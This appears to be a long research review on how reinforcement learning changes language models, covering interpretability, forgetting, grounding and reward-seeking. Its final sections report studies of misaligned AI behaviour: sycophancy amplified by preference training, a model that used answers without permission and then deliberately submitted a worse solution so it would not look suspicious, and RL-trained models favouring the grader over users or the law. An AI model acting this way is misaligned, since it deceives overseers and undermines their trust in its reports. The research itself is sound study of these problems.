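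A tool-using agent may need little knowledge of how its environment works to succeed on a narrow set of tasks, but it needs that knowledge to succeed broadly, and good records can supply it. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will still need to learn partly during use where no one can model the environment well in advance, and that how fast they can interact will limit how fast they learn.

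## What does reinforcement learning change inside a model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) on text problems usually changes a pretrained language model's internal activity only slightly, and much of the change concerns how the model lays out its answers. Imitating another model's solutions changes the activity far more and damages the model's other abilities more. This difference seems to depend mainly on what text the model trains on, because a model that passively imitates text from an RL run also keeps most of its abilities. Agents that learn by RL from scratch develop much more, including a memory for places, so the changes in language models may be small partly because pretraining has already developed most of what they need.

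### Comparing features before and after training

A language model's activity at one layer is a list of numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, because the model spreads each piece of information over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in this activity that each correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a paragraph break.

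A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that finds features by learning to take the activity apart and rebuild it. If $a$ is the activity, $d_k$ the direction of feature $k$ and $f_k$ the strength of that feature at the moment, then

$$a \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

where $b$ is a constant. One autoencoder for a small model had a dictionary of 12,288 features for activity of only 1,536 numbers, but it could use just 32 features at a time. This limit encourages each feature to stand for something specific. Researchers then look at the text where a feature is strongest to work out what it responds to.

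Two autoencoders trained separately may divide the same activity up differently, so researchers can't compare a model before and after training by giving each version its own dictionary. One solution is to train a single autoencoder on activity from both versions. Another is a crosscoder, which uses the same feature strengths for both versions but learns a separate direction for each. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, use the lengths of the two directions to work out which version a feature belongs to:

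$$r_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{trained}}\rVert}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_k^{\text{trained}}\rVert}$$

If the two directions are equally long, $r_k$ is 0.5 and both versions share the feature. If the direction is nine times as long in the trained version, $r_k$ is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to that version.

These methods report some false differences between models and miss some real ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out that many features that crosscoders assign to one model represent concepts both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested ten models that had each acquired a narrow behaviour through fine-tuning, and standard crosscoders found a feature behind the behaviour in only four or five of them, depending on the settings.

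An autoencoder can also rebuild activity well from the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data, for which researchers know the true features. One autoencoder accounted for 89% of the variation in the data, but the average similarity between each true feature and the closest feature it learned was only 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. Synthetic data can help test whether RL creates new features, because researchers know which ones existed beforehand.

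### Learning the answer format

In 2026, researchers used a shared autoencoder to track the features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of RL on mathematics. The model was rewarded only for correct answers inside a particular tag or box. Its features changed gradually and only slightly. The largest change near the output was more than four times the largest change in the early layers. The features that grew the most were ones that responded to paragraph breaks, breaks between steps and the markers around answers.

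In one school-level problem, the model worked out the right answer before RL but left out the tag. After RL, it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag. To separate format from mathematics, the researchers used a strict score, which counted only right answers in the required format, and a lenient score, which counted right answers in any format. They also strengthened the formatting features in the original model's activity, without training it.

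| Model | Strict score (%) | Lenient score (%) | Answers in the required format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original with formatting features strengthened | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Strengthening the features worked about as well as RL. The differences in the lenient score are within the margin of error, so this run gives little evidence that RL made the model better at mathematics.

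Longer training did improve it. Progress had leveled off early because the researchers had been lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. After another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the lenient score was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same test. The share of answers in the required format rose much more, from 10.8% to 98.3%.

The researchers also found a set of features the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the RL-trained model cut its lenient score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 points of the 34-point gain from RL. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the original. RL may therefore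 have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already begin. A search for new features would miss this kind of change.

Other results from the same work also suggest that RL elicits abilities the model already has. In a related model, RL corrected the answers to 29 GSM8K problems, all of which the original model could solve within 64 attempts. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% achieved with RL. On harder problems, though, the examples raised accuracy only to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for RL.

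Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested whether RL changes how a model represents its own mistakes. They trained probes to detect three kinds of reasoning error in 13 copies of a model saved during RL. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the differences between copies were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Another probe told early copies from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than guessing on the reasoning steps.

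Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL makes a model more likely to give its best reasoning first, without changing that reasoning. But in their run, accuracy on the first attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, a gain so small that the model's reasoning might not have needed to change much.

### The same problems, learned in two ways

To compare RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Shi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL copies wrote their own solutions and received a score for the final answer. The SFT copies imitated correct solutions by a larger model. Using a crosscoder that covered the base model and both of its trained copies, the researchers found that the three models shared most of their features. SFT added many features found almost only in the SFT copy, while RL added few features specific to the RL copy. The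 same pattern appeared in a Llama model.

The RL copy and the SFT copies trained on the same problems but not the same data, although Shi and colleagues describe the data as identical. The SFT copies learned from text written by another model, and their learning rate was 50 times the RL copy's. Either difference could have produced the extra features. A fairer control would have been a third copy that imitated the RL copy's correct solutions at the same learning rate.

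The features most specific to RL also kept changing during training, while those most specific to SFT settled early. Some of this change may come from the method, because the researchers trained a separate crosscoder for each saved copy of the model, and they note that separate crosscoders can learn different features. But the same method found stable features for SFT.

The RL copies practised only mathematics, yet they improved on some tests of science and common sense. To find out why, Shi and colleagues examined the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL copy got right. They looked for features that were more active in the RL copy at the end of the question, then kept those that stood out on all five tests. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

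When the researchers switched these features off in the RL copies, the copies got 14% to 46% of the selected questions wrong, depending on the model and test. When they strengthened the same features in the base models, those models got 12% to 56% right. The features had similar effects on two tests the researchers had not used to find them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the base model got all the selected questions wrong and the RL copy got them all right, so any disturbance could only help the first and hurt the second. Strengthening the features made the smaller base model right on 28% of the selected questions from PIQA, one of the two additional tests. But PIQA questions have only two possible answers, so whenever the model switched from its wrong answer, it became right. Changing randomly chosen features by the same amount would show whether the 50 and 16 features are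 special, but Shi and colleagues do not report doing this.

### How much of the transfer is answer format?

The accuracy on whole tests shows how far the benefits of mathematics practice spread.

| Test | Qwen3-4B: base | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
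| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

The largest gain by far is the smaller model's 30 points on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%, almost exactly what the base model scored. A model that gets 78.5% on elementary science questions probably has more common sense than that score indicates. It may have known many of the answers but been unable to handle the format of the test. The larger model could already do this test, and its score fell slightly after RL.

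The same problem affects the case against SFT. The larger model's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1%, but SFT may have damaged its ability to answer questions in this format rather than its common sense. Apart from CommonsenseQA, the gains from RL range from 0.6 to 11 points. Giving the base models a few examples of the format before each test would help show how much of the gain is real transfer.

### How simple are the changes to the weights?

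Researchers can also compare a model's weights before and after training. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$, and split it into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots$$

Each pattern is the product of two lists of numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, scaled by a size $\sigma_i$. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers, but describing one pattern takes only two lists of 4,000 numbers and its size.

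Cai and colleagues kept only the largest pattern in each matrix, scaled it to match the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. The resulting model was on average about 99% as accurate as the model after RL. This overstates the share of the improvement that the pattern explains, because the base model already had some of that accuracy. Even so, the same method worked much worse for models trained by SFT or by imitating a stronger model. The weights of those models had also changed 10 to 100 times as much as they did under RL.

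Another apparent difference between RL and SFT came from rounding. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced this to bfloat16, a number format that stores only two or three significant digits. If a weight is 1 and an update adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1. With a more precise format, the model performed just as well, but the changes were no longer confined to a small share of the weights. The changes also did not reduce exactly to a few patterns, which is compatible with the other result as long as the smaller patterns have little effect on accuracy.

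Probes trained on a model may still work after further training has substantially changed its internal activity. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on versions of those models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes were about as accurate as before. In a preliminary run, models trained only with RL had almost the same activity as their base models, with a similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the models that imitated DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos warns that these few RL models are not enough to draw conclusions about RL in general.

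### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training a model on a new task can damage its older abilities, an effect researchers call forgetting. Bansal and colleagues found that RL on mathematics left scores on other subjects nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They also compared how the models represented paragraphs from Wikipedia. A score of 1 means that the paragraphs have the same relations to one another as in the original model. The RL model scored 0.94, and an equally accurate SFT model scored 0.56.

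"RL's Razor" argues that a task usually has many solutions, and RL tends to find one close to what the model already does. In the paper's simplest example, a network sees a handwritten digit and must give any even label if the digit is even, or any odd label if it is odd. Suppose the digit is a 4, and the network gives 40% probability to the label 4, 10% to the label 0 and 50% to odd labels. The closest perfect solution removes the odd labels and keeps the even ones in proportion, which gives 80% to 4 and 20% to 0. Supervised fine-tuning might instead use examples that label every even digit 0, which would push that label to 100%.

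The KL divergence measures how far a new set of probabilities $q$ is from the original set $p_0$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, for the closest solution and log 10, or about 2.30, for the solution that always answers 0. Both are perfectly accurate, so they earn the same reward. RL ends up near the closest solution because it strengthens right answers that the network already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest solution if answers are simply right or wrong and the network meets certain mathematical conditions, which real networks generally don't. Their RL runs had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so a penalty can't explain the result.

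In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task, calculated with the two sets of probabilities swapped, predicted forgetting almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.96). In language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. The researchers then worked out the closest perfect solution for the digits and used it to generate examples for SFT. The network trained on these examples forgot even less than the one trained with RL. Another network, trained to imitate an RL-trained one, matched it on both the old and new tasks.

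Learning from failures doesn't seem to be the reason that models forget less with RL. In the same experiments, a version of RL that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers, but took them from sources other than the model itself, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from failures may still help a model find valid shortcuts, as it did in Abdulsalam's invented grammar.

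### Imitating text from a reinforcement learning run

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with SFT in larger language models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. The SFT examples came from a larger Llama model. A negative loss means the average score on other tasks rose slightly.

| Task practised | Gain from SFT | Loss on other tasks | Gain from RL | Loss on other tasks |
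|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They then tested how closely the training text has to follow the model's current behaviour. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the questions, it forgot little or nothing. SFT on the answers produced during an RL run led to slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

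This last experiment is close to a yoked control, with the RL model as the active partner. It suggests that a model can keep its old abilities without acting, as long as it trains on suitable text, though here that text came from RL.

RL's Razor does not easily explain why the model forgot so much when trained on answers it had written beforehand. Training a model only on its own correct answers should lead it to the closest solution. But Chen and colleagues used at most five answers per question and trained on them repeatedly, so the model may have learned those particular texts instead of the wider range of answers it could have given. For a small Llama model trained to follow instructions, the KL divergence was 52.4 after this kind of SFT and 2.6 after RL.

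The KL divergence also predicts forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. When the small Llama model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers moved it further than SFT on its own earlier answers did (48.4 against 39.3), but its scores on other tasks fell less (28.9 points against 34.6).

RL can cause forgetting too. Chen and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which one peak of a probability distribution represented old knowledge and another had to move to a new task. RL left the old peak largely intact when the new task was nearby, but began to damage it as the distance grew. Developers usually apply RL to tasks that a model can already do some of the time, which may be one reason RL appears to cause so little forgetting.

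### Agents that start from scratch

Reinforcement learning can have much larger effects on a network that has learned nothing beforehand. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents in ForageWorld, a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the squares around it and has to find food and water while avoiding predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. When an agent dies, it starts again in a world with a different layout.

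The agents learned to explore in loops that returned to the starting point and covered new ground each time. Later they moved mostly between patches they had already found. They preferred patches they had visited recently or that had provided more food, so they must have remembered something about each one. Agents without a memory did not survive for long. A separate decoder could also use an agent's internal activity to predict its position 50 to 100 steps later.

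Simmons-Edler and colleagues see this as strong evidence of planning. Earlier studies had reported planning in networks trained by RL, but in simpler environments that required it. In ForageWorld, planning helps but isn't necessary. But an agent with regular habits might have a predictable position even without a plan. Also, as with the Othello probes, decoding alone can't show that the agent uses the information.

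Besides learning from reward, these agents had to estimate their position relative to the starting point, and this extra task significantly affected their internal activity. The experiment also does not show that the agents had to act to learn any of this, because it did not compare them with a passive network trained on records of their journeys.

### A short stage after a long one

The ForageWorld agents and the language models differ in at least three ways besides the type of network. The agents had no prior training, received a new view of the world after every step, and were trained entirely with RL. The language models had already learned from vast amounts of text, and in most of these experiments they received only a score. For DeepSeek-R1, RL was a short stage after pretraining. Small changes from RL in a language model therefore don't show that interaction in general teaches little.

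Some evidence suggests that the starting model and the length of training matter. In the experiments on answer format, models already tuned for mathematics gained little from RL once the researchers excluded gains from format. The untuned base version gained about 10 to 15 points, and the longer run with the smaller model also produced a real improvement. These results come from small models trained for a few thousand steps at most, so they don't show what much longer RL does to the features of a leading model.

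Bansal and colleagues' method of starting RL at different points in pretraining could separate these explanations. Researchers could track each copy's features with one shared dictionary to see whether RL changes them more when the model has learned less from text. A yoked control for each copy would show how much of that change depends on the model acting for itself.

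## Does conversation with people connect a model's words to the world?

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything. The best-known argument that human feedback makes them refer only requires people to evaluate the model's answers, not converse with it. It is easier to test whether a model works towards a shared understanding with the person it is talking to. Early training on human preferences made models do this less, but training on the outcomes of whole conversations has made them better at it.

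Researchers use "grounding" to mean both connecting words to the world and establishing a shared understanding between speakers. Suppose Maria tells a friend, "Meet me at the bank." Her words refer to something if "the bank" picks out a real place. She and her friend share an understanding only if they have the same branch in mind, which the friend can check by asking, "The one by the station?" A chatbot could ask the same useful question even if its words referred to nothing.

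### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer, and not only to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His example is a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unknown words, so the learner never gets from the words to the things they stand for.

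In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad accepts that people learn most words through other words. He estimates that someone who already knew about 1,000 words could learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. But he argues that the learner must connect those first words to the world directly, by recognising and handling the things they name.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, because it has had access only to the form of the language.

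Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment to fail when a castaway asked it for something practical, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore consider a version in which the castaways never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. In this version the octopus is not expected to fail, so the argument rests entirely on the intuition that its messages are meaningless.

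Once the octopus has cut the cable, it is no longer a passive learner, because it sends messages and receives replies that depend on them. If the argument works, it also shows that conversation can't connect a learner's words to the world when the learner receives only text.

### How human feedback could supply reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about the world, and that its outputs get their meaning from those states. They start from a theory of representation that philosophers developed for animals.

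The theory first requires that an internal state carry information about something through a chain of causes. A language model has never encountered uranium, but it has learned from text written by people who have, or who learned about it from others. Most people's connection to uranium is just as indirect.

A state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it, which means that the state exists because carrying that information was useful in the past. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't have that function, so they don't represent it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, gives the example of a frog whose fly detector exists because it helped earlier frogs eat. If the frog snaps at a pellet, it has made a mistake, because the detector's function is to find flies.

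Pretraining seems to give a model's internal states the wrong kind of function, because the model succeeds by predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Preference training can add a standard from outside the text. If developers ask raters to favour accurate answers, training will preserve internal states that help the model answer accurately. Those states help by carrying information about the world, so that becomes their function. If the model then names the wrong capital city, it has misrepresented the world.

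Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining alone. They think it can give a model's words reference in limited domains, and cite the models that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves.

On this account, a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a model's words to the world. In the robot system SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps and a separate controller carried them out. The robot's successes and failures did not change the language model, so having a body did not help connect its words to the world. Developers trained a later model, RT-2, to turn images and instructions into successful movements, which may have strengthened its connection to the world. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe systems like RT-2 as the most interesting recent cases, because their training links perception, action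 and success.

Their argument does not require interaction either, because it also covers direct preference optimisation on answers the model did not write. Of the three ingredients of interaction, the argument relies only on evaluation, and a model can learn passively from other people's evaluations.

Reference in this sense also makes no difference to what a model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random parameters happen to match those of a trained one. The two would give the same answers, but only the trained model's words would refer to anything, because its states have a history of selection. No test of the models' behaviour or internal activity could reveal this difference.

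### Do raters reward the truth?

The argument from human feedback assumes that training selects for accuracy, but raters may reward answers they like. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how a small bias among raters can grow during training. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

Let $p$ be the chance that the model agrees with the false belief before training, $R$ the learned reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over replies that agree, $m_0$ the average over replies that don't, and $Z$ the average over all replies. If training optimises reward and penalty perfectly, the chance of agreeing changes by

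$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 62% of the time. A standard reward model would score agreement about 0.5 higher. A model that originally agreed 30% of the time would agree 54% of the time after training with $\beta = 0.5$, and 76% with the weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.25$. But a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would agree just 3% of the time after training with $\beta = 0.5$. The bias therefore has the largest effect when the model was undecided between agreeing with the user and correcting them.

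Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests two Llama models after preference training and reports that this training systematically increases indifference to the truth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state can have the function of tracking the world even if it often gets the world wrong. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. This explains how a state can misrepresent something, but not why its function should be to track the truth rather than raters' approval. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes a sycophantic model as one that accurately tracks the wrong target.

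The answer probably depends on how the raters judged responses. If they looked up the facts, training selected for accuracy on those facts, but if they went by how convincing a response sounded, it selected for sounding convincing. A program that checks proofs or runs code selects better for correctness, within the limits of what it can check, but then the standard no longer comes from human feedback.

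### Can a model borrow its connection to the world?

Cojocariu objects that the rater, rather than the model, is connected to the world. The frog's survival depended on catching flies, whereas the model receives a number based on someone else's judgment of a text. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model trained on Earth. The settlers soon start using "outside" differently, because going outside without protection is fatal. The model may still recommend stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

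Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's words connect to the world through other people, but say this explains how the words came to refer and doesn't show that they fail to refer. The uranium example only partly supports them. Harnad would answer that someone who learns about uranium from a book already understands words like "metal" and "heavy" from direct experience, while a text-only model has no such words. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that sensory experience only connects words to further representations, which themselves need a connection to the world. They and Harnad therefore disagree about whether some words need direct contact with the world, which experiments on language models can't easily settle.

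Others argue that a model's words can refer to things through training text alone, without human feedback or senses. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises two versions of this view. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in training text have a history of use. A person can refer to the mathematician Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, because other speakers have long used the name for him. Steffen Koch argues that a model can inherit the reference of names in much the same way.

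*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a name takes more than repeating it. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, the borrower must also intend to use the name for whatever earlier speakers meant by it. If a model has no intentions, it can't borrow a name in this way, so the dispute about reference becomes a dispute about whether models have intentions.

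Rhee accepts that reference can pass through language but thinks that a history of use leaves too much unexplained, such as how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee proposes that a word refers through a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, uses and ways of correcting mistakes. People judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether they can answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places and accept corrections. Text contains traces of these profiles, and training turns those traces into patterns of activity inside the model.

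As evidence, Rhee points to features inside models that respond to particular people, places and things. It is indirect, as Rhee acknowledges, and supports only a limited form of reference that depends on human language. But conversation has a role in Rhee's proposal, because accepting a correction is part of referring to something.

Reynolds asks a more practical question, which is whether a model's new errors can still be corrected. Training on text or ratings passes on corrections that people have already made. Once training ends, the model needs a current source of information, such as a search tool, a measurement or a user who knows better. A settler on Mars could tell the model that there is no fresh air outside, and it could correct its advice. But the correction normally lasts only for that conversation, so the next settler may get the same bad advice unless the system saves the correction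 or developers train on it.

### How people check that they understand each other

Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, in a 1991 account that Coelho Mollo and Millière quote, describe how people in conversation try to make sure they have understood each other. A listener may ask for clarification ("Which Friday do you mean?") or acknowledge what the speaker said ("I see"). A speaker may check whether an explanation made sense before going on. Each act gives the other person a chance to correct a misunderstanding before it causes trouble.

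Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models act to establish shared understanding in conversation. They had models write some of the turns in existing conversations between people, then compared these with what the people had said. The models used fewer clarifications, acknowledgments and similar acts than the people did, and tended to respond as if shared understanding already existed. The researchers also found that training on the preference data of the time reduced such acts further.

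One likely reason is that raters compared single replies. Suppose users who ask for a restaurant booking "on Friday" mean this Friday 60% of the time and next Friday 40% of the time. If a rater who knows the right date prefers a correct booking to a question, and a question to a wrong booking, guessing "this Friday" beats asking in 60% of comparisons. Asking would almost always lead to the right booking, but one turn later, and raters don't score that turn.

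Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) later found similar problems in longer exchanges when they analysed logs of people talking to language models in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. The models were a third as likely as the people to start a clarification, and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Failures early in a conversation also predicted later breakdowns.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving a model all its instructions at once with revealing them over several turns. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came bit by bit. The models often guessed at missing details, tried to give a final answer too soon, and then relied too heavily on it.

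### Three ways to learn from conversation

A model can learn from conversation in at least three ways, which differ in whether its own replies affect what it learns from.

| Training on | What the model learns from | Does its reply change what the other person says next? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of dialogue | What other speakers said | No |
| Ratings of single replies | A score for its own reply | No, the exchange ends there |
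| The course of a live conversation | What the other person says next and how the conversation turns out | Yes |

Transcripts include plenty of clarifying questions, so a model can learn passively what they look like and when people ask them. It can learn from ratings how good a reply seems in isolation. But it can learn what its own question or guess leads to only through a live conversation.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested training of the third kind in *CollabLLM*. They had a language model play the user, continued the conversation after each candidate reply, and rewarded replies that led to better conversations. This method could therefore reward a clarifying question for leading to a better answer. On writing, programming and mathematics tasks, the trained model performed 18.5% better than the baselines on average, and model judges rated it 46.3% higher for interactivity. In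 a test with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

The *CollabLLM* result suggests that models tended not to ask questions partly because their training did little to encourage it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model had to take part in the conversations to learn what it did, because there was no yoked control, such as a second copy trained to imitate the most successful of the same conversations. The training also used a simulated user, which may be more patient or predictable than a person.

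Real users supply a different kind of information. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues trained models on conversations from WildChat, an archive of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. In one method, they used a person's follow-up message to revise the model's previous answer. If someone replied that an answer was too technical, for example, the revision would be simpler. The trained models were better than strong baselines at following instructions and adapting to individual users.

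But the people in the archive were responding to ChatGPT, not to the model being trained. That model was in much the same position as the toddlers who watched a recording of an experimenter responding to another child. In *CollabLLM*, the responses did depend on the model's own replies, but they came from a simulated person.

Infants get replies from real people, and those replies depend on what the infant has just done. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to keep learning from its own conversations with real people. Such training could also strengthen the case that the model's words refer to things in the world if it rewarded the model when its advice worked, for instance when a user reported that a repaired program now ran. Rewarding the model for pleasing the user would bring back the problem of sycophancy.

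## Does reinforcement learning give models goals that text does not?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a language model more inclined to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when it has learned that its developers want something else. The best evidence comes from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, and an attempt to find the same effect in another model failed. Text can also teach a model what graders reward, and a model can acquire the same inclination without RL by imitating suitable examples.

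### What counts as a goal

A chatbot that praises its users may have a habit of writing praise, or it may have the goal of pleasing them. The two look the same until the chatbot learns that a particular user hates praise. It will then stop if it has the goal and carry on if it has only the habit. In this sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour changes with its beliefs about how to bring something about. The system doesn't need feelings, and a "belief" is just information that it has and can act on.

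A model trained with RL to earn reward doesn't necessarily have reward as a goal. The reward determines how training changes the model, but in the usual setup it never appears in the text the model reads. In principle, a model could earn the maximum reward on every training problem by memorising good answers, without representing reward.

Training also doesn't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right, where the coin always was during training. Passive learning has the same problem. One network meant to recognise pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

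Still, a model could come to pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another model that rates answers, or a monitor that watches the model after release. The definition covers models that pursue the grader's approval, whether for its own sake or to protect some other goal. A model may be reward-seeking in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

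Some recent models reason explicitly about their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model was evidently using that representation, but the result doesn't show what it would do if the grader rewarded something its developers disliked.

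### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out, researchers have to change the model's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes too. The simplest way is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, some models recognised the test. One sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward this.

They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes news articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where some claim is true, and the model under test learns to predict them, as in pretraining. They used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each claim. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on that information, because the model might otherwise have simply copied the behaviour.

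Most of the claims were about harmless programming style choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. A model that starts using double quotes after learning that the grader rewards them may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, models did make inferences of this kind.

To solve this, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single quotes, while another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then took the share of programs in which the first copy used double quotes and subtracted the share in which the second copy did. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in favour of the grader. The gap would be negative if the model followed users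 instead, and zero if it ignored both. When averaging over several styles, the researchers compared log-odds instead of percentages, because a style that a model already uses 95% of the time has little room to rise.

They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect this version had learned its goal less thoroughly than the others, and the original model already leaned towards the grader.

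### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then tested four copies of o3, saved at different points in an RL run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Over 14 programming tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest copies, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so RL had not just made the model more responsive to everyone's preferences.

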